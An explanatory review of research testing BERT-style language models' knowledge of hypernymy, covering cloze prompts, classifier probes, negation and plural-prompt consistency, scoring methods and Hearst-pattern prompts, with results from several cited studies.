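# How Consistent Is the Category Knowledge of BERT-Style Language Models?

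## Category knowledge in language models and two ways to test it

Hypernymy is the relation between the name of a kind and the name of a broader kind that contains it. A robin is a kind of bird, so "bird" is a hypernym of "robin", and "robin" is a hyponym of "bird". People use this relation in much of their everyday inference. For example, someone who hears that a neighbour keeps a canary can infer that it has a beak and feathers because a canary is a bird.

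Language models learn from text, without being given a list of categories. BERT, a model that researchers at Google released in 2018, learned English by guessing missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. It completes "A robin is a ___" with "bird", but that answer is consistent with two explanations. BERT might have acquired a general hierarchy that works in any wording and for words it has seldom seen, or it might have stored many pairs of words that appeared close together in its training text.

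### What makes a hierarchy

Many pairs of words are associated even though neither word names a kind of the other. "Robin" is associated with "nest", "worm" and, in Britain, "Christmas card". Hypernymy has a structure that these associations lack.

Category membership has a direction, since every robin is a bird but most birds are not robins. Goodwin and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, treat it as a relation between sets, in which the set of warthogs lies inside the set of pigs because every warthog is a kind of pig. Association has no direction, so knowing only that "robin" and "bird" belong together gives no reason to accept "a robin is a bird" and reject "a bird is a robin".

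Hypernymy is also transitive. If all robins are birds and all birds are animals, then all robins are animals, and nobody has to learn that last fact separately. Association isn't transitive, because "canary" goes with "cage" and "cage" goes with "fight", but it doesn't follow that "canary" goes with "fight".

The third property is that hypernymy holds between senses of words, and one spelling can have several senses. This is easy to overlook because it is usually not visible in examples. "Orange" is a fruit in one sense and a colour in another. Treating the two senses as one breaks the chain of hypernyms, because a blood orange is an orange and orange is a colour, but a blood orange is not a colour. A model with a real hierarchy would have to keep the two senses apart and work out from the sentence which one is meant.

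### WordNet and the category norms

Researchers need an answer key to mark a model's answers right or wrong. Most keys in this field draw on two sources, which differ considerably in what they record.

WordNet, a lexical database of English from Princeton University, is organized by sense. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) defines a word as a form (the string of letters) paired with a sense. The database groups synonyms into sets, each representing one sense, and links the sets with pointers, including pointers from each sense to its hypernym. The noun "leaf" has three entries. The leaf of a plant has "plant organ" as its hypernym, the leaf of a book has "sheet", and the hinged leaf of a table has "section". By Miller's count, the 1995 database held more than 118,000 forms and more than 90,000 senses, and about 17% of its words had more than one sense.

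The chains can be long. WordNet places "canary" under "finch" and "finch" under "passerine", and the chain continues through "bird" and "vertebrate" to "animal". All five are correct hypernyms of "canary", though few people would say "passerine" if asked what a canary is.

To compile category norms, a psychologist names a category, gives volunteers a short time to list its members, and counts how often each word comes up. According to *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing* (Zheng, Brady and colleagues, 2026), the most widely used set is the one William Battig and William Montague published in 1969, which covers 56 categories and is based on answers from 442 American students. Norms supply familiar categories and typical members, but they are a poor authority on what belongs to a category because they measure what comes to mind, which varies with place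 and time. For example, Zheng and colleagues note that "blue tit", the second most frequent bird in a recent British set, does not appear on the Australian list.

Test builders often combine the two sources. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, took nine categories from the norms (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable) and searched WordNet for nouns that belong to each. They kept only nouns with a single sense. This makes the correct answers unambiguous, but it excludes words with several senses, such as "orange", so such a test cannot show whether a model tells senses apart.

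### How a model fills a blank

BERT is a masked language model: it learns by restoring hidden words from the text on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took the idea from the cloze task, a test from the 1950s in which people fill gaps in a passage. At a blank, the model computes a score s for every entry in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

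P(word | text on the left, text on the right) = exp(s of that word) / sum of exp(s) over the whole vocabulary

The probabilities add up to one, so a higher probability for "bird" means a lower one for something else. The vocabulary is a fixed list of words and pieces of words. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) explains that using pieces keeps the list short enough to make calculating these probabilities practical. For example, BERT splits "scrolling" into "scroll" and "##ing" (*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, 2020). Each blank takes one vocabulary entry, so a category name that is split into pieces cannot be the answer to a single blank, regardless of what the model has learned about it.

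The output is a ranking of the model's entire vocabulary, and a researcher has to decide how to score it. In open-vocabulary scoring, the answer can be any word in the vocabulary. This test is demanding and sometimes unfair, because if the answer key for "robin" lists only "bird", the true answer "animal" counts as a mistake. Closed-set scoring compares only the probabilities of a fixed list of category words, such as the nine above. "Bird" then counts as the model's answer if it is more probable than the other eight, even if the model gives a higher probability to "pigeon", a wrong answer that is a co-hyponym of "robin" (another member of the same category).

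A causal language model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, learns to predict the next word from the words before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) contrasts this with masked prediction, which uses all the visible words before and after the blank. The distinction hardly matters for "A robin is a ___", because everything informative comes before the blank. It matters a great deal for "A ___ perches in its nest", where a masked model can use "perches" and "nest" but a causal model has only "A". Anyone who tests a causal model must therefore put the blank last or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to whole sentences. When the two kinds of model score differently, some of the difference may come from the form of the question.

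A language model first turns words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Earlier systems used static embeddings, which give each word form the same vector in every sentence. Word2vec learns these vectors by training a small network to predict the words within a fixed distance of a given word, GloVe fits them to statistics of which words occur together, and fastText adds information from parts of words. In all three, "orange" has the same vector whether it means the fruit or the colour. BERT computes contextual embeddings, which depend on the sentence, so "orange" gets different vectors in "she peeled an orange" and "orange paint". Contextual embeddings can therefore represent different senses of a word, but they may not separate them correctly.

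Contextual embeddings also make research harder, because BERT gives "robin" a different vector in each sentence, so researchers have to choose which sentences to use. Ravichander and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia, and when BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces.

### Cloze prompts and probes

There are two common ways to look for hypernymy in such a model. A cloze prompt is a sentence with a blank, which the model fills without any further training. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal vectors, to find out what can be read from them. (Many papers use "probe" for both, which causes some confusion.)

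A cloze prompt measures behaviour, specifically which word the model makes most probable in a blank, given a particular wording. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the wording. Reference books contain sentences of the form "A robin is a ___", so a model could complete the prompt by recalling such text. Ravichander and colleagues warn that a designer with good intuitions may choose a template so well suited to the relation that matching the template looks the same as understanding the relation. They suspect that searching for templates automatically may remove the dependence on the designer's intuitions but make it less certain that the template draws out the intended kind of knowledge.

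A probe instead trains a separate classifier on the model's word vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged. The researcher assembles pairs of words, some in the hypernymy relation and some not, and places each word in a sentence. The model turns the two words into vectors, w1 for the candidate hyponym and w2 for the candidate hypernym. Ravichander and colleagues then join four vectors end to end: w1, w2, the difference w2 − w1, and the element-by-element product of w1 and w2. The classifier takes the combined vector as input and learns to output yes or no. Swapping the two words leaves the product the same but changes the sign of the difference, so a classifier could learn the direction of the relation from this input.

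A good score on such a test means that the vectors hold information that a classifier can use to tell hypernym pairs from other pairs. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it predicts words. A well-known problem is that a classifier can also score well while ignoring the first word in each pair. Some words, such as "animal", are hypernyms in many pairs. If "animal" is usually the right answer in the training pairs, the classifier can learn to answer yes whenever "animal" is the second word. Ravichander and colleagues guard against this with a second classifier that receives only the hypernym's vector. If that classifier beats chance, the pairs contain clues to the answer that don't depend on how the two words are related.

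A model can therefore complete a prompt correctly because the sentence is familiar, even if it has not learned the relation. A probe can also succeed because its classifier learned a regularity from its own training pairs, even if the model does not encode that regularity. These errors have different causes, so success on one kind of test does not show that a result from the other is reliable.

### What would count as systematic knowledge

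The idea of systematicity comes from cognitive science. Goodwin and colleagues take their example from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who observed in 1988 that an English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John". The words and grammar contribute the same thing to both sentences, so the speaker has nothing extra to learn.

Ravichander and colleagues turn this into two requirements for category knowledge. The first is that a model that has learned a fact should apply it across contexts. If it completes "A robin is a ___" with "bird", it should complete "Robins are ___" with "birds", and it should accept "bird" in place of "robin" in a sentence about nests. They call this syntagmatic generalization, after Ferdinand de Saussure's term for relations between words that occur together in a text. The second, paradigmatic generalization, is that the knowledge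 should extend to new words. Whatever separates true pairs from false ones among familiar nouns should also separate them among nouns that were not used to train the classifier. Knowledge that meets both requirements is systematic in this sense, as opposed to a stock of stored pairs.

Neither demand implies the other. A table that listed "robin" and "bird" in every possible phrasing would meet the first but fail the second, because it would not cover new nouns. A rule that could categorize any noun, but only in the singular, would meet the second but not the first.

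Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to the first demand. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, define semantic consistency as making the same decision on texts that mean the same, and they count the plural test as a case of it. To show how accuracy and consistency can differ, they describe a hypothetical model that answers two versions of ten questions and gets eight right in each, for an accuracy of 80% both times. But it misses the last two questions in one version and the first two in the other, so its answer changes on four of the ten. Its paired accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly in every version, is only 60%. Paired accuracy is the better measure of knowledge here because a model can be consistent without knowing the answers, as it would be if it answered "bird" to everything.

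How much this matters depends on what one wants from the model. Ravichander and colleagues distinguish two attitudes in the research, which they call instrumentative and agentive. Researchers with the instrumentative attitude treat a model as a store of knowledge and aim to extract pairs such as robin-bird for use in another system. Those with the agentive attitude treat the model as an agent and ask what it understands.

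Someone mining a language model for category knowledge can tolerate inconsistency between wordings. She can try twenty wordings, check each against a sample of pairs whose answers she already knows, and keep only the best. If the plural wording fails, for example, she doesn't use it. The wording she keeps must be reliable, but the others don't have to agree with it.

To say that a model *understands* that robins are birds is also to predict how it will answer questions nobody has asked it yet. A failure on the plural is direct evidence against that claim, since a person who knows that a robin is a bird also knows that robins are birds. Ravichander and colleagues want consistency because they hope artificial agents will reason as people do. A more modest reason is that if a model's answers depend on the wording, a correct answer to one question gives little reason to expect a correct answer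 to the next, and that expectation is why it was worth saying that the model understands.

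## Filling in the category word: the first tests on BERT

The nouns in the first tests of BERT's category knowledge come from an experiment on people. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed volunteers simple sentences in three parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and asked whether each was true. During the task they recorded electrical activity at the scalp to look for the N400 brain response, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits badly with what came before.

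"Vehicle" produced a larger response than "bird" after both "A sparrow is a" and "A sparrow is not a". This means the response was larger for false affirmative sentences and for true negative ones. It depended on whether the two nouns matched, not on whether the sentence was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers first work out the proposition "a sparrow is a vehicle" and only then deny it.

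### Eighteen nouns and a blank

In *What BERT Is Not* (2020), Allyson Ettinger, a linguist at the University of Chicago, turned these sentences into cloze prompts. She took her material from experiments in which the N400 did not reflect information that people use when they have time to think. She reasoned that the same information might be difficult for a language model, and was not asking whether BERT works like a brain.

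The category test uses Fischler's 18 nouns and nine category words. Ettinger replaced one noun, "bass", with "salmon" because "bass" has other meanings. Each noun appears in four sentences, affirmative and negative, with a matching and a mismatched category, for 72 in all. Every category word is a single entry in BERT's vocabulary.

Ettinger also put a full stop after the blank, to make BERT more likely to predict one final word rather than the start of a phrase such as "small brown bird". Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, reran her tests with and without the full stop. On another of her tests, which asks for the last word of a two-sentence story, BERT had the expected word among its five most probable answers 52.9% of the time with the full stop and 3% of the time without it. They report a similar trend for the category sentences.

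Ettinger tested two sizes of BERT, BERT-base with 110 million parameters and BERT-large with 340 million. With open-vocabulary scoring, BERT-base ranked the category as the most probable word for 7 of the 18 nouns (38.9%), and BERT-large did so for 8 (44.4%). Both ranked it among the top five for all 18. Whenever the category wasn't ranked first, the top word repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Ettinger concluded that BERT is "very strong at associating nouns with hypernyms", though she warned that small test sets call for conservative conclusions.

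### Adding "not"

Almost any noun makes "A robin is not a ___" true, so the blank has no single correct answer. Ettinger instead compared the probabilities of two words, the matching category ("bird") and a mismatched one ("tree"). Both models gave the matching category the higher probability for every noun, in affirmative and negative sentences alike. They were therefore right on every affirmative sentence but scored 0% on the negative ones, where the matching category makes the sentence false.

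The top answers look much the same with and without "not". BERT-large's five most probable words after "A robin is a" are "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". After "A robin is not a", they are "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

*Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* objects that the test relies on the model's grasp of the nouns, so it may not isolate reasoning about "not". But BERT chose correctly between birds and trees in every affirmative sentence, so a poor grasp of the nouns can hardly explain its score of zero on the negative ones.

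BERT does better with negative sentences that people might actually say. Ettinger added 64 sentences from a later brain study, half of them natural ("Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___") and half less so ("Vitamins and proteins aren't very ___"). BERT-base gave the true word the higher probability in 87.5% of the natural negative sentences and BERT-large in 100%, but both scored 0% on the less natural ones. Each of these percentages rests on only eight comparisons. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences are easier because similar statements are more common in the training text. (People show a comparable pattern: according to *Informative Use of Negation*, some studies find that the N400 does respond to "not" when there is a good reason to use it.)

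Two later studies may soften the result less than they first seem to. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) built larger sets of affirmative and negative pairs and counted how often adding "not" changed the model's top answer. BERT-base's answer changed on 16.7% of the original items and 53.5% of the items in one of the new sets, and they suggest that the small original set may have skewed earlier findings. However, this measure counts any change, even to a wrong answer. BERT-large's top answer for "robin" changes from "bird" to "robin" when "not" is added, which counts as sensitivity although "A robin is not a robin" is false.

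Lialin and colleagues applied Ettinger's measure to other models. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT trained on about ten times as much text, scored 33.3% on the negative sentences, and the four sizes of GPT-2 scored between 16.7% and 38.9%. Most of this apparent success with "not" could come from nouns that the models had already put in the wrong category. If "not" had no effect on a model, it would rank "bird" and "tree" in the same order in the affirmative and negative sentences. It would then get exactly one of the two right, and its affirmative and negative scores would add up to 100%. RoBERTa scored 66.7% on the affirmative sentences, so its scores do add up to 100%, and GPT-2's add up to between 83% and 106%, depending on the size of the model.

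These results don't rule out category knowledge, because BERT could encode the fact that robins are birds and still handle "not" badly. Ettinger points out that BERT learns to predict words, not to judge truth, and "not" often does little to narrow down the next word. But the results do undermine reading a high probability for "bird" in the affirmative sentence as a judgement that a robin is a bird. If "bird" gets a higher probability than "tree" whether the sentence says "is" or "is not", a mere association between "robin" and "bird" would produce the same pattern.

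### From 18 items to 576

Eighteen items are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. A model that was right 85% of the time would still get all 18 right about once in twenty attempts. Ravichander and colleagues therefore enlarged the set to 576 singular prompts for the same nine categories, using their single-sense nouns from WordNet and leaving out named entities.

BERT did much worse on these. With open-vocabulary scoring, the category was BERT's top answer for 23.09% of items, down from 38.89%, and was in its top five for 48.96%, down from 100%. With closed-set scoring over the nine category words, accuracy fell from 100% to 67.53%.

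The fall is too large to be due to chance in a small sample, so Fischler's nouns must be easier. If BERT's true top-five rate were 48.96% on them too, the chance of getting all 18 right would be less than one in 300,000. Fischler's nouns include "robin", "trout", "car" and "hammer", whereas the larger set includes "imaret", a hostel for pilgrims in Turkey. The single-sense rule probably contributes to the difference, since common words tend to have several senses. "Car" would fail the rule because WordNet also lists the railway kind.

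The rarer WordNet nouns in the larger set do not fully explain the drop, which also appears with more familiar words. Shivagunde and colleagues built one of their sets from the category norms, which list words that came to mind for ordinary volunteers. On its 770 affirmative sentences, BERT-base had the category in its top five for 58.4% and as its top answer for 28.5%.

They also asked two people to complete 100 of the sentences with one word each. On average, the people's answers matched the key only 58.5% of the time. BERT's 28.5% should be compared with this figure, since a person who knows what a robin is may still write something other than the listed word. BERT still reaches only about half the human score.

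### One item, two scores

The gap between 23.09% and 67.53% on the same 576 prompts comes entirely from the scoring method. For "An aircraft is a ___", the answer key lists "vehicle". BERT's three most probable words are "glider", "helicopter" and "aircraft", so its top answer is wrong under open-vocabulary scoring. Closed-set scoring compares only the nine category words, and the same prediction counts as correct because BERT ranks "vehicle" first among them, followed by "bird" and "building".

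To see how both can happen, suppose BERT gives "glider" 10%, "helicopter" 8%, "aircraft" 6%, "vehicle" 1% and "bird" 0.3%. Closed-set scoring discards the first three words because they are not on the list, so "vehicle" wins with 1%. The score shows only that BERT ranked "vehicle" above eight other words, most of them implausible for an aircraft.

The open-vocabulary score is more informative here. A glider is a kind of aircraft, so BERT has given a hyponym where the sentence needs a hypernym. Closed-set scoring cannot detect this error because its list contains no kinds of aircraft.

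Closed-set scoring works better, however, for "A bedbug is an ___". BERT's top three words are "animal", "insect" and "object". Open-vocabulary scoring marks "animal" wrong, although a bedbug is an animal, while closed-set scoring correctly gives credit for "insect".

But this item has another flaw. "Insect" is the only one of the nine category words that begins with a vowel, and both of the insect prompts that Ravichander and colleagues print use "an". Under closed-set scoring, a model could get such prompts right without knowing anything about insects. Ettinger had already noticed that BERT is very good at using "a" and "an" to restrict its predictions to words with the right kind of first letter.

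### What the wrong answers were

To see what lay behind the low open-vocabulary score, Ravichander and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 items by the kind of error in BERT's top answer:

| Kind of answer | Share of the 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A generic word, often a part of speech | 30% | "An imaret is a noun" |
| A valid hypernym missing from the key | 14% | |
| A fragment of the word itself | 12% | "A penknife is a pen" |
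| The same word again | 10% | "A yacht is a yacht" |
| Unexplained | 34% | "horse", "dog" |

The valid hypernyms were marked wrong because the answer key omits them. If the sample is representative, 14% of all top answers marked wrong are correct, and counting them would raise BERT's open-vocabulary accuracy from 23% to about 34%. This is a rough estimate from seven items, but it suggests that unlisted answers explain only part of the gap between 23% and 67.53%.

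"Noun" is an odd answer because it describes the word "imaret", whereas an imaret is a building. BERT plausibly learned to answer this way from text about words, such as dictionary entries, where a part of speech often follows an unfamiliar term. The answer fits any noun, so it is no evidence of what BERT has learned about imarets.

The fragments suggest that BERT also uses another shortcut, copying part of the hyponym. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that BERT was trained on many true sentences in which the hypernym is part of the hyponym, as in "a steamboat is a boat". The last part of an English compound usually names its category, so BERT is right when it copies "boat" from "steamboat" but wrong when it copies "pen" from "penknife".

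Of the 17 unexplained answers, three were "horse" and two were "dog". Ravichander and colleagues think that when a prompt is unfamiliar, BERT may fall back on words it gives a high probability in general. Five answers are too few to establish this, but it would fit with the generic answers, since in both cases the form of the sentence seems to influence the prediction more than the noun does.

### The lead over word2vec

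An accuracy of 67.53% means little without knowing what simpler methods achieve. Always choosing the largest category gives 22.92%, about double the one in nine that equal categories would give. For the static embeddings, Ravichander and colleagues used no sentence at all. They took the vector of the hyponym, u, and the vector of each category word, v, and chose the category with the highest cosine similarity:

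cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. Another test gave BERT only the word followed by a blank ("robin ___"), without "is a".

| Method | Closed set, 18 items | Closed set, 576 items | Open vocabulary, top five, 576 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full sentence | 100% | 67.53% | 48.96% |
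| word2vec | 83.33% | 60.59% | 18.06% |
| GloVe | 88.89% | 58.16% | 3.3% |
| BERT, bare word | 44.44% | 30.56% | 2.08% |
| Largest category | 11.11% | 22.92% | – |
| fastText | 22.22% | 12.15% | 0% |

BERT gets 40 more of the 576 closed-set items right than word2vec, a lead of about seven percentage points. The word2vec method uses cosine similarity, which is symmetric, so "robin" is exactly as similar to "bird" as "bird" is to "robin", and the method cannot represent that one kind contains the other. It still puts three in five nouns into the right category. Association alone can therefore produce most of the correct answers on the closed-set test, and BERT's score on it is poor evidence for a hierarchy.

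Even BERT's seven-point lead is open to doubt, because BERT's input includes "a" or "an" and the static embeddings' input does not. If the article helped BERT get 40 insect items right that it would otherwise have missed, that would account for the whole lead. Ravichander and colleagues do not report the score by category, so the size of this effect is unknown. However, fastText does no better than random guessing among nine words, so static embeddings do not automatically do well on the test.

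The open-vocabulary column is more favourable to BERT. The category is among its top five words for 48.96% of the items, against 18.06% for word2vec. Similarity alone tends to bring up other members of the category, such as "sparrow" for "robin", and other forms of the same word. BERT's advantage depends on the words "is a", since its score drops to 2.08% when it is given only the bare word.

This could mean that BERT has learned what "is a" expresses, or that it has learned which words usually follow "is a" in print and picks the one most closely associated with the noun. The second account would explain "noun" and "horse" as well as "bird", and it fits the negation result. Distinguishing the two accounts requires prompts in more than one wording. When Ravichander and colleagues reworded the same 576 questions in the plural, BERT scored lower than word2vec.

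## Plural and reworded prompts

To test whether rewording a prompt changes BERT's answer, Ravichander and colleagues rewrote each of their 576 singular prompts in the plural, so that "A robin is a ___" became "Robins are ___". They also made the nine category words plural, and again took the most probable of the nine as BERT's answer.

BERT's accuracy fell from 67.53% on singular prompts to 44.1% on plural ones. Some mistakes involved very common nouns. BERT gave "flowers" a higher probability than "birds" after "Robins are", and "trees" a higher probability than "vehicles" after "Cars are", although it had chosen "bird" and "vehicle" in the singular.

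BERT was right in both forms for 36.63% of the items, only in the singular for 30.9%, only in the plural for 7.4%, and in neither for 25%. As numbers of items, that is:

| | Plural right | Plural wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular right | 211 | 178 | 389 |
| Singular wrong | 43 | 144 | 187 |
| Total | 254 | 322 | 576 |

BERT categorized 389 nouns correctly in the singular, but only 211 of these (54%) correctly in the plural. Of the 187 nouns it got wrong in the singular, it got 43 (23%) right in the plural. BERT was therefore more than twice as likely to get the plural right if it had got the singular right. This loose link may not come from a shared fact about each noun. Familiar nouns are probably easier in any wording, and that alone would make BERT tend to get the same nouns right in both forms.

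### The comparison with static embeddings

Word2vec, which has no sentence to reword, did better than BERT on the plural. The last column of this table follows from the other figures:

| Method | Singular | Plural | Both | Plural right when singular right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full sentence | 67.53% | 44.10% | 36.63% | 54% |
| word2vec | 60.59% | 54.69% | 43.75% | 72% |
| GloVe | 58.16% | 50.17% | 35.24% | 61% |
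| BERT, bare word | 30.56% | 39.76% | 20.66% | 68% |
| Largest category | 22.92% | 22.92% | 22.92% | 100% |
| fastText | 12.15% | 11.11% | 1.91% | 16% |

Word2vec's accuracy is six percentage points lower in the plural than in the singular, and BERT's is 23 points lower. Word2vec is right in both forms for 252 items, 41 more than BERT. The last column means little without the accuracy beside it, because always choosing the largest category would be perfectly consistent but usually wrong. With Fischler's 18 familiar nouns, BERT gets all 18 right in the singular but only 14 in the plural, while word2vec and GloVe get all 18 right in the plural.

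In the bare-word row, BERT sees only the noun and a blank. Adding "is a" to the singular raises the number of right answers from 176 to 389, while adding "are" to the plural raises it only from 229 to 254. BERT does better with a bare plural than with a bare singular, so plural nouns themselves don't seem to be the difficulty. Nearly all of the difference between the singular and plural prompts comes from something that "is a" contributes and "are" doesn't.

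One possible explanation is that "is a" makes a noun likely, while many other kinds of words can follow "Robins are", including "small", "common" and "found". Closed-set scoring ignores those words, but the nine words it compares may all have low probabilities, so slight differences among them decide the answer. Another possible explanation is the article itself.

### The article before the blank

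In singular prompts, "an" before the blank can reveal the answer "insect", the only one of the nine category words that begins with a vowel. Plural prompts have no article, so they lack this clue. Ravichander and colleagues print the prompts for two insects, bumblebees and bedbugs. BERT predicted "insect" for both in the singular, where the prompts included "an", but in the plural it predicted "birds" for bumblebees and "fish" for bedbugs.

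The other insect prompts probably also use "an", judging from these two and from similar tests, which usually fit the article to the answer. Ettinger's file of test items, *lm diagnostics negsimp*, has "A hammer is not an" before "insect", and *NEG-1500-SIMP-TEMP*, a later extension of her set, has "A dog is an animal".

The article "an" could explain almost all of the fall in accuracy. The largest category has 132 of the 576 items. If this category is insects, "an" could have led BERT to the right answer for every one of them in the singular, and BERT could have got every one wrong in the plural. In that case, BERT would have been right about the other 444 nouns 257 times in the singular and 254 times in the plural. Of those 257, it would have got 211 right in the plural as well, or 82% instead of 54%.

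This is the most extreme case the totals allow, and the truth is probably much less extreme. But it shows that the fall from 67.53% to 44.1% can't be taken at face value without scores for each category, which the paper doesn't give. A simple fix would be to test every noun with both "a" and "an" and add the probabilities.

Some inconsistency remains even if the article revealed the category of every insect. BERT got 178 nouns right only in the singular, and at least 46 of them are not insects. Its four plural errors on Fischler's 18 nouns include "cars are trees" and "robins are flowers". The article can't have revealed "vehicle" or "bird" in the singular, since "a" fits eight of the nine categories.

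### Frequent plurals and split words

Some category words are more common than others, and a common word can be more probable than the correct one even if the noun in the prompt doesn't raise its probability. Suppose that "trees" has a probability of 0.02% after both "They are" and "Cars are", while "vehicles" rises from 0.001% after "They are" to 0.015% after "Cars are". The test records "trees" as the answer, even though the word "cars" made "vehicles" fifteen times more likely and didn't change the probability of "trees".

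One way to correct for this is to subtract what the model would predict without the noun:

adjusted score of a word = log P(word | "Cars are ___") − log P(word | "They are ___")

With these invented numbers, the adjusted score picks "vehicles". Ravichander and colleagues didn't make this correction, but their printed examples suggest that it would matter. "Trees" and "fish" are each among the three most probable categories for four of the six plural prompts, including "Cars are" and "Aircraft are". In the singular, "tree" and "fish" each appear for only one of the six. "Fish" may have an added advantage in the plural because its singular and plural forms are the same, so its frequency includes both uses.

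The comparison with word2vec is less damaging to BERT than it looks, because BERT's scores are affected by how often a word follows "are" and word2vec's cosine similarity is not. Still, adjusting BERT's scores for this would only show that "cars" makes "vehicles" more likely. That isn't enough to show that BERT knows what cars are, since word2vec captures the same association without any sentence.

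The objection that BERT splits some words into pieces is weaker. BERT can't answer with a plural category word that it splits, but seven of the nine appear among its printed answers, so at most "tools" and "vegetables" could have this problem. BERT may also split rare plurals in the prompt, such as "bedbugs", which might affect its answers. But this can't explain every error, because "aircraft" is the same word in the singular and plural, and BERT chose "vehicle" for "An aircraft is a ___" but "fish" for "Aircraft are ___".

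BERT's plural answers are thus less consistent than we would expect if it knew the categories, but the test probably exaggerates the gap. The plural is also only one way to reword a prompt, and a sentence with "are" may be unusually bad at eliciting a category. Other rewordings keep the noun singular.

### Other ways to ask for a category

Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, suspected that very simple prompts had hidden some of what BERT knows. They tested BERT-base on 863 words from the 1969 category norms, using several prompt wordings. The words covered 25 categories whose names are single entries in BERT's vocabulary. They considered a plural prompt but rejected it because BERT splits many of the 25 plural category names into multiple tokens.

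They scored the answers in several ways. The strictest score accepts only the category in the norms and lets BERT answer with any word in its vocabulary. A second version of this score removes the given word from BERT's answers, so if its top answer to "A robin is a ___" is "robin", the next word is scored instead. The most lenient score also removes the given word, but accepts either the category in the norms or any word above the given word in WordNet's hypernym chain.

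| Prompt | Category in the norms | Same, given word removed | Any listed hypernym, given word removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A x is a ___ | 30.3% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| A x is a type of ___ | 16.2% | 31.4% | 43.0% |
| a ___, such as a x | 48.3% | 50.3% | 57.6% |
| My favorite ___ is a x | 35.7% | 35.7% | 50.8% |

(Prompts with an added sentence or a second member of the category also raised the scores in some versions.)

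The prompt "is a type of" states the relation more explicitly than "is a", yet it roughly halves BERT's accuracy by the strictest score. Most of the difference comes from the scoring. The gap between the two prompts is 14 percentage points by the strictest score, seven when BERT can't repeat the given word, and less than four when other hypernyms count as well. BERT often continued "A robin is a type of" with "robin" and ranked a sensible answer second. Hanna and Mareček also tried "kind", "category" and "sort" in place of "type" and found no significant difference.

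Repetition can also distort comparisons between models. *BALAUR* (Mircea and Cheung, 2023), which presents a method for building word relations into a model's training, tested two versions of BERT-large on 5,217 prompts of the form "In the context of hypernymy, a x is a type of ___". Google's version filled the blank by repeating x in 50.17% of the prompts, while a version that Mircea and Cheung trained with a cheaper procedure did so in 87.81%.

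The researchers' own model gave a correct top answer in 0.88% of cases, compared with 1.78% for Google's. But its average accuracy over the top five answers was higher, at 14.72% against 11.77%. Looking only at the top answers would have made it seem worse at identifying hypernyms. The figures are low partly because the answer key accepts only a word's direct hypernyms in WordNet and counts more general ones as wrong.

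The article before the blank can also prevent BERT from giving an answer it would otherwise give, instead of giving the answer away. Hanna and Mareček always put "a" before the blank in "A x is a ___", so BERT had little chance of answering "animal" or "instrument". They therefore also averaged BERT's predictions over "x is a", "x is an" and "x is a type of". With the given word removed, this average did no better than "is a" on the categories in the norms (38.2% against 38.7%), but it scored higher for any listed hypernym (53.0% against 46.6%), partly because BERT could now predict words that begin with a vowel.

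### Hearst patterns

The most successful of the four prompts, "a ___, such as a x", uses a pattern that long predates BERT. Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, proposed finding hypernym pairs by searching ordinary text for a few fixed patterns. For example, "birds such as robins" implies that robins are birds, as does "robins and other birds", which reverses the order. Hearst chose patterns that are easy to recognize, occur often in many kinds of text, and indisputably indicate the relation.

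A Hearst pattern also shows the direction of the relation, because it has a fixed place for the more general word. People write "birds such as robins" but not "robins such as birds". Methods that compare words by the contexts they appear in have no equivalent of this. *Hearst Patterns Revisited* (Roller, Kiela and Nickel, 2018) compared the two approaches on several hypernymy tasks and found that simple pattern methods consistently did better on common benchmarks.

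It makes sense that a Hearst pattern is a good prompt for BERT, because BERT was trained to fill blanks in text, and some of those blanks must have come right before "such as". This also makes its success hard to interpret. BERT may produce "bird" because it has learned that the word before "such as" names a kind to which the next word belongs, or because it has learned which nouns tend to come before "such as robins".

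Some of the errors support the less flattering account. Hanna and Mareček found that BERT often answered "few", as in "a few, such as Minneapolis". "Few" isn't a hypernym, but it continues the sentence in natural English. It was among BERT's 15 most probable answers for 438 of 1,500 words in a harder set of test items. The prompt doesn't restrict the blank to categories, and BERT filled it as it would any other blank.

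"My favorite ___ is a x" has a similar weakness. BERT's top answer was "word" for 305 of the 1,500 harder items, and its next four most frequent answers covered another 427, so five answers accounted for almost half of the set. "Is a type of" was much less repetitive; BERT gave no single top answer for more than 37 words. But the mistakes with this prompt could be stranger. For the colour "mauve", BERT proposed "wine", "coffee" and "grape", which are things that may be mauve.

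Hanna and Mareček checked by hand 100 of the "such as" answers that had been scored as wrong against the norms, and judged 35 of them correct. "Felony", for example, is a hypernym of "embezzlement" even though the norms list "crime". They therefore estimate the prompt's true accuracy at 66.4%. A similar check for "My favorite" gave 76%, which reverses the ranking of the two prompts. That figure needs some caution because the answers to this prompt included words such as "thing", "subject" and "topic" for medicines, and accepting such general words makes the test much less informative.

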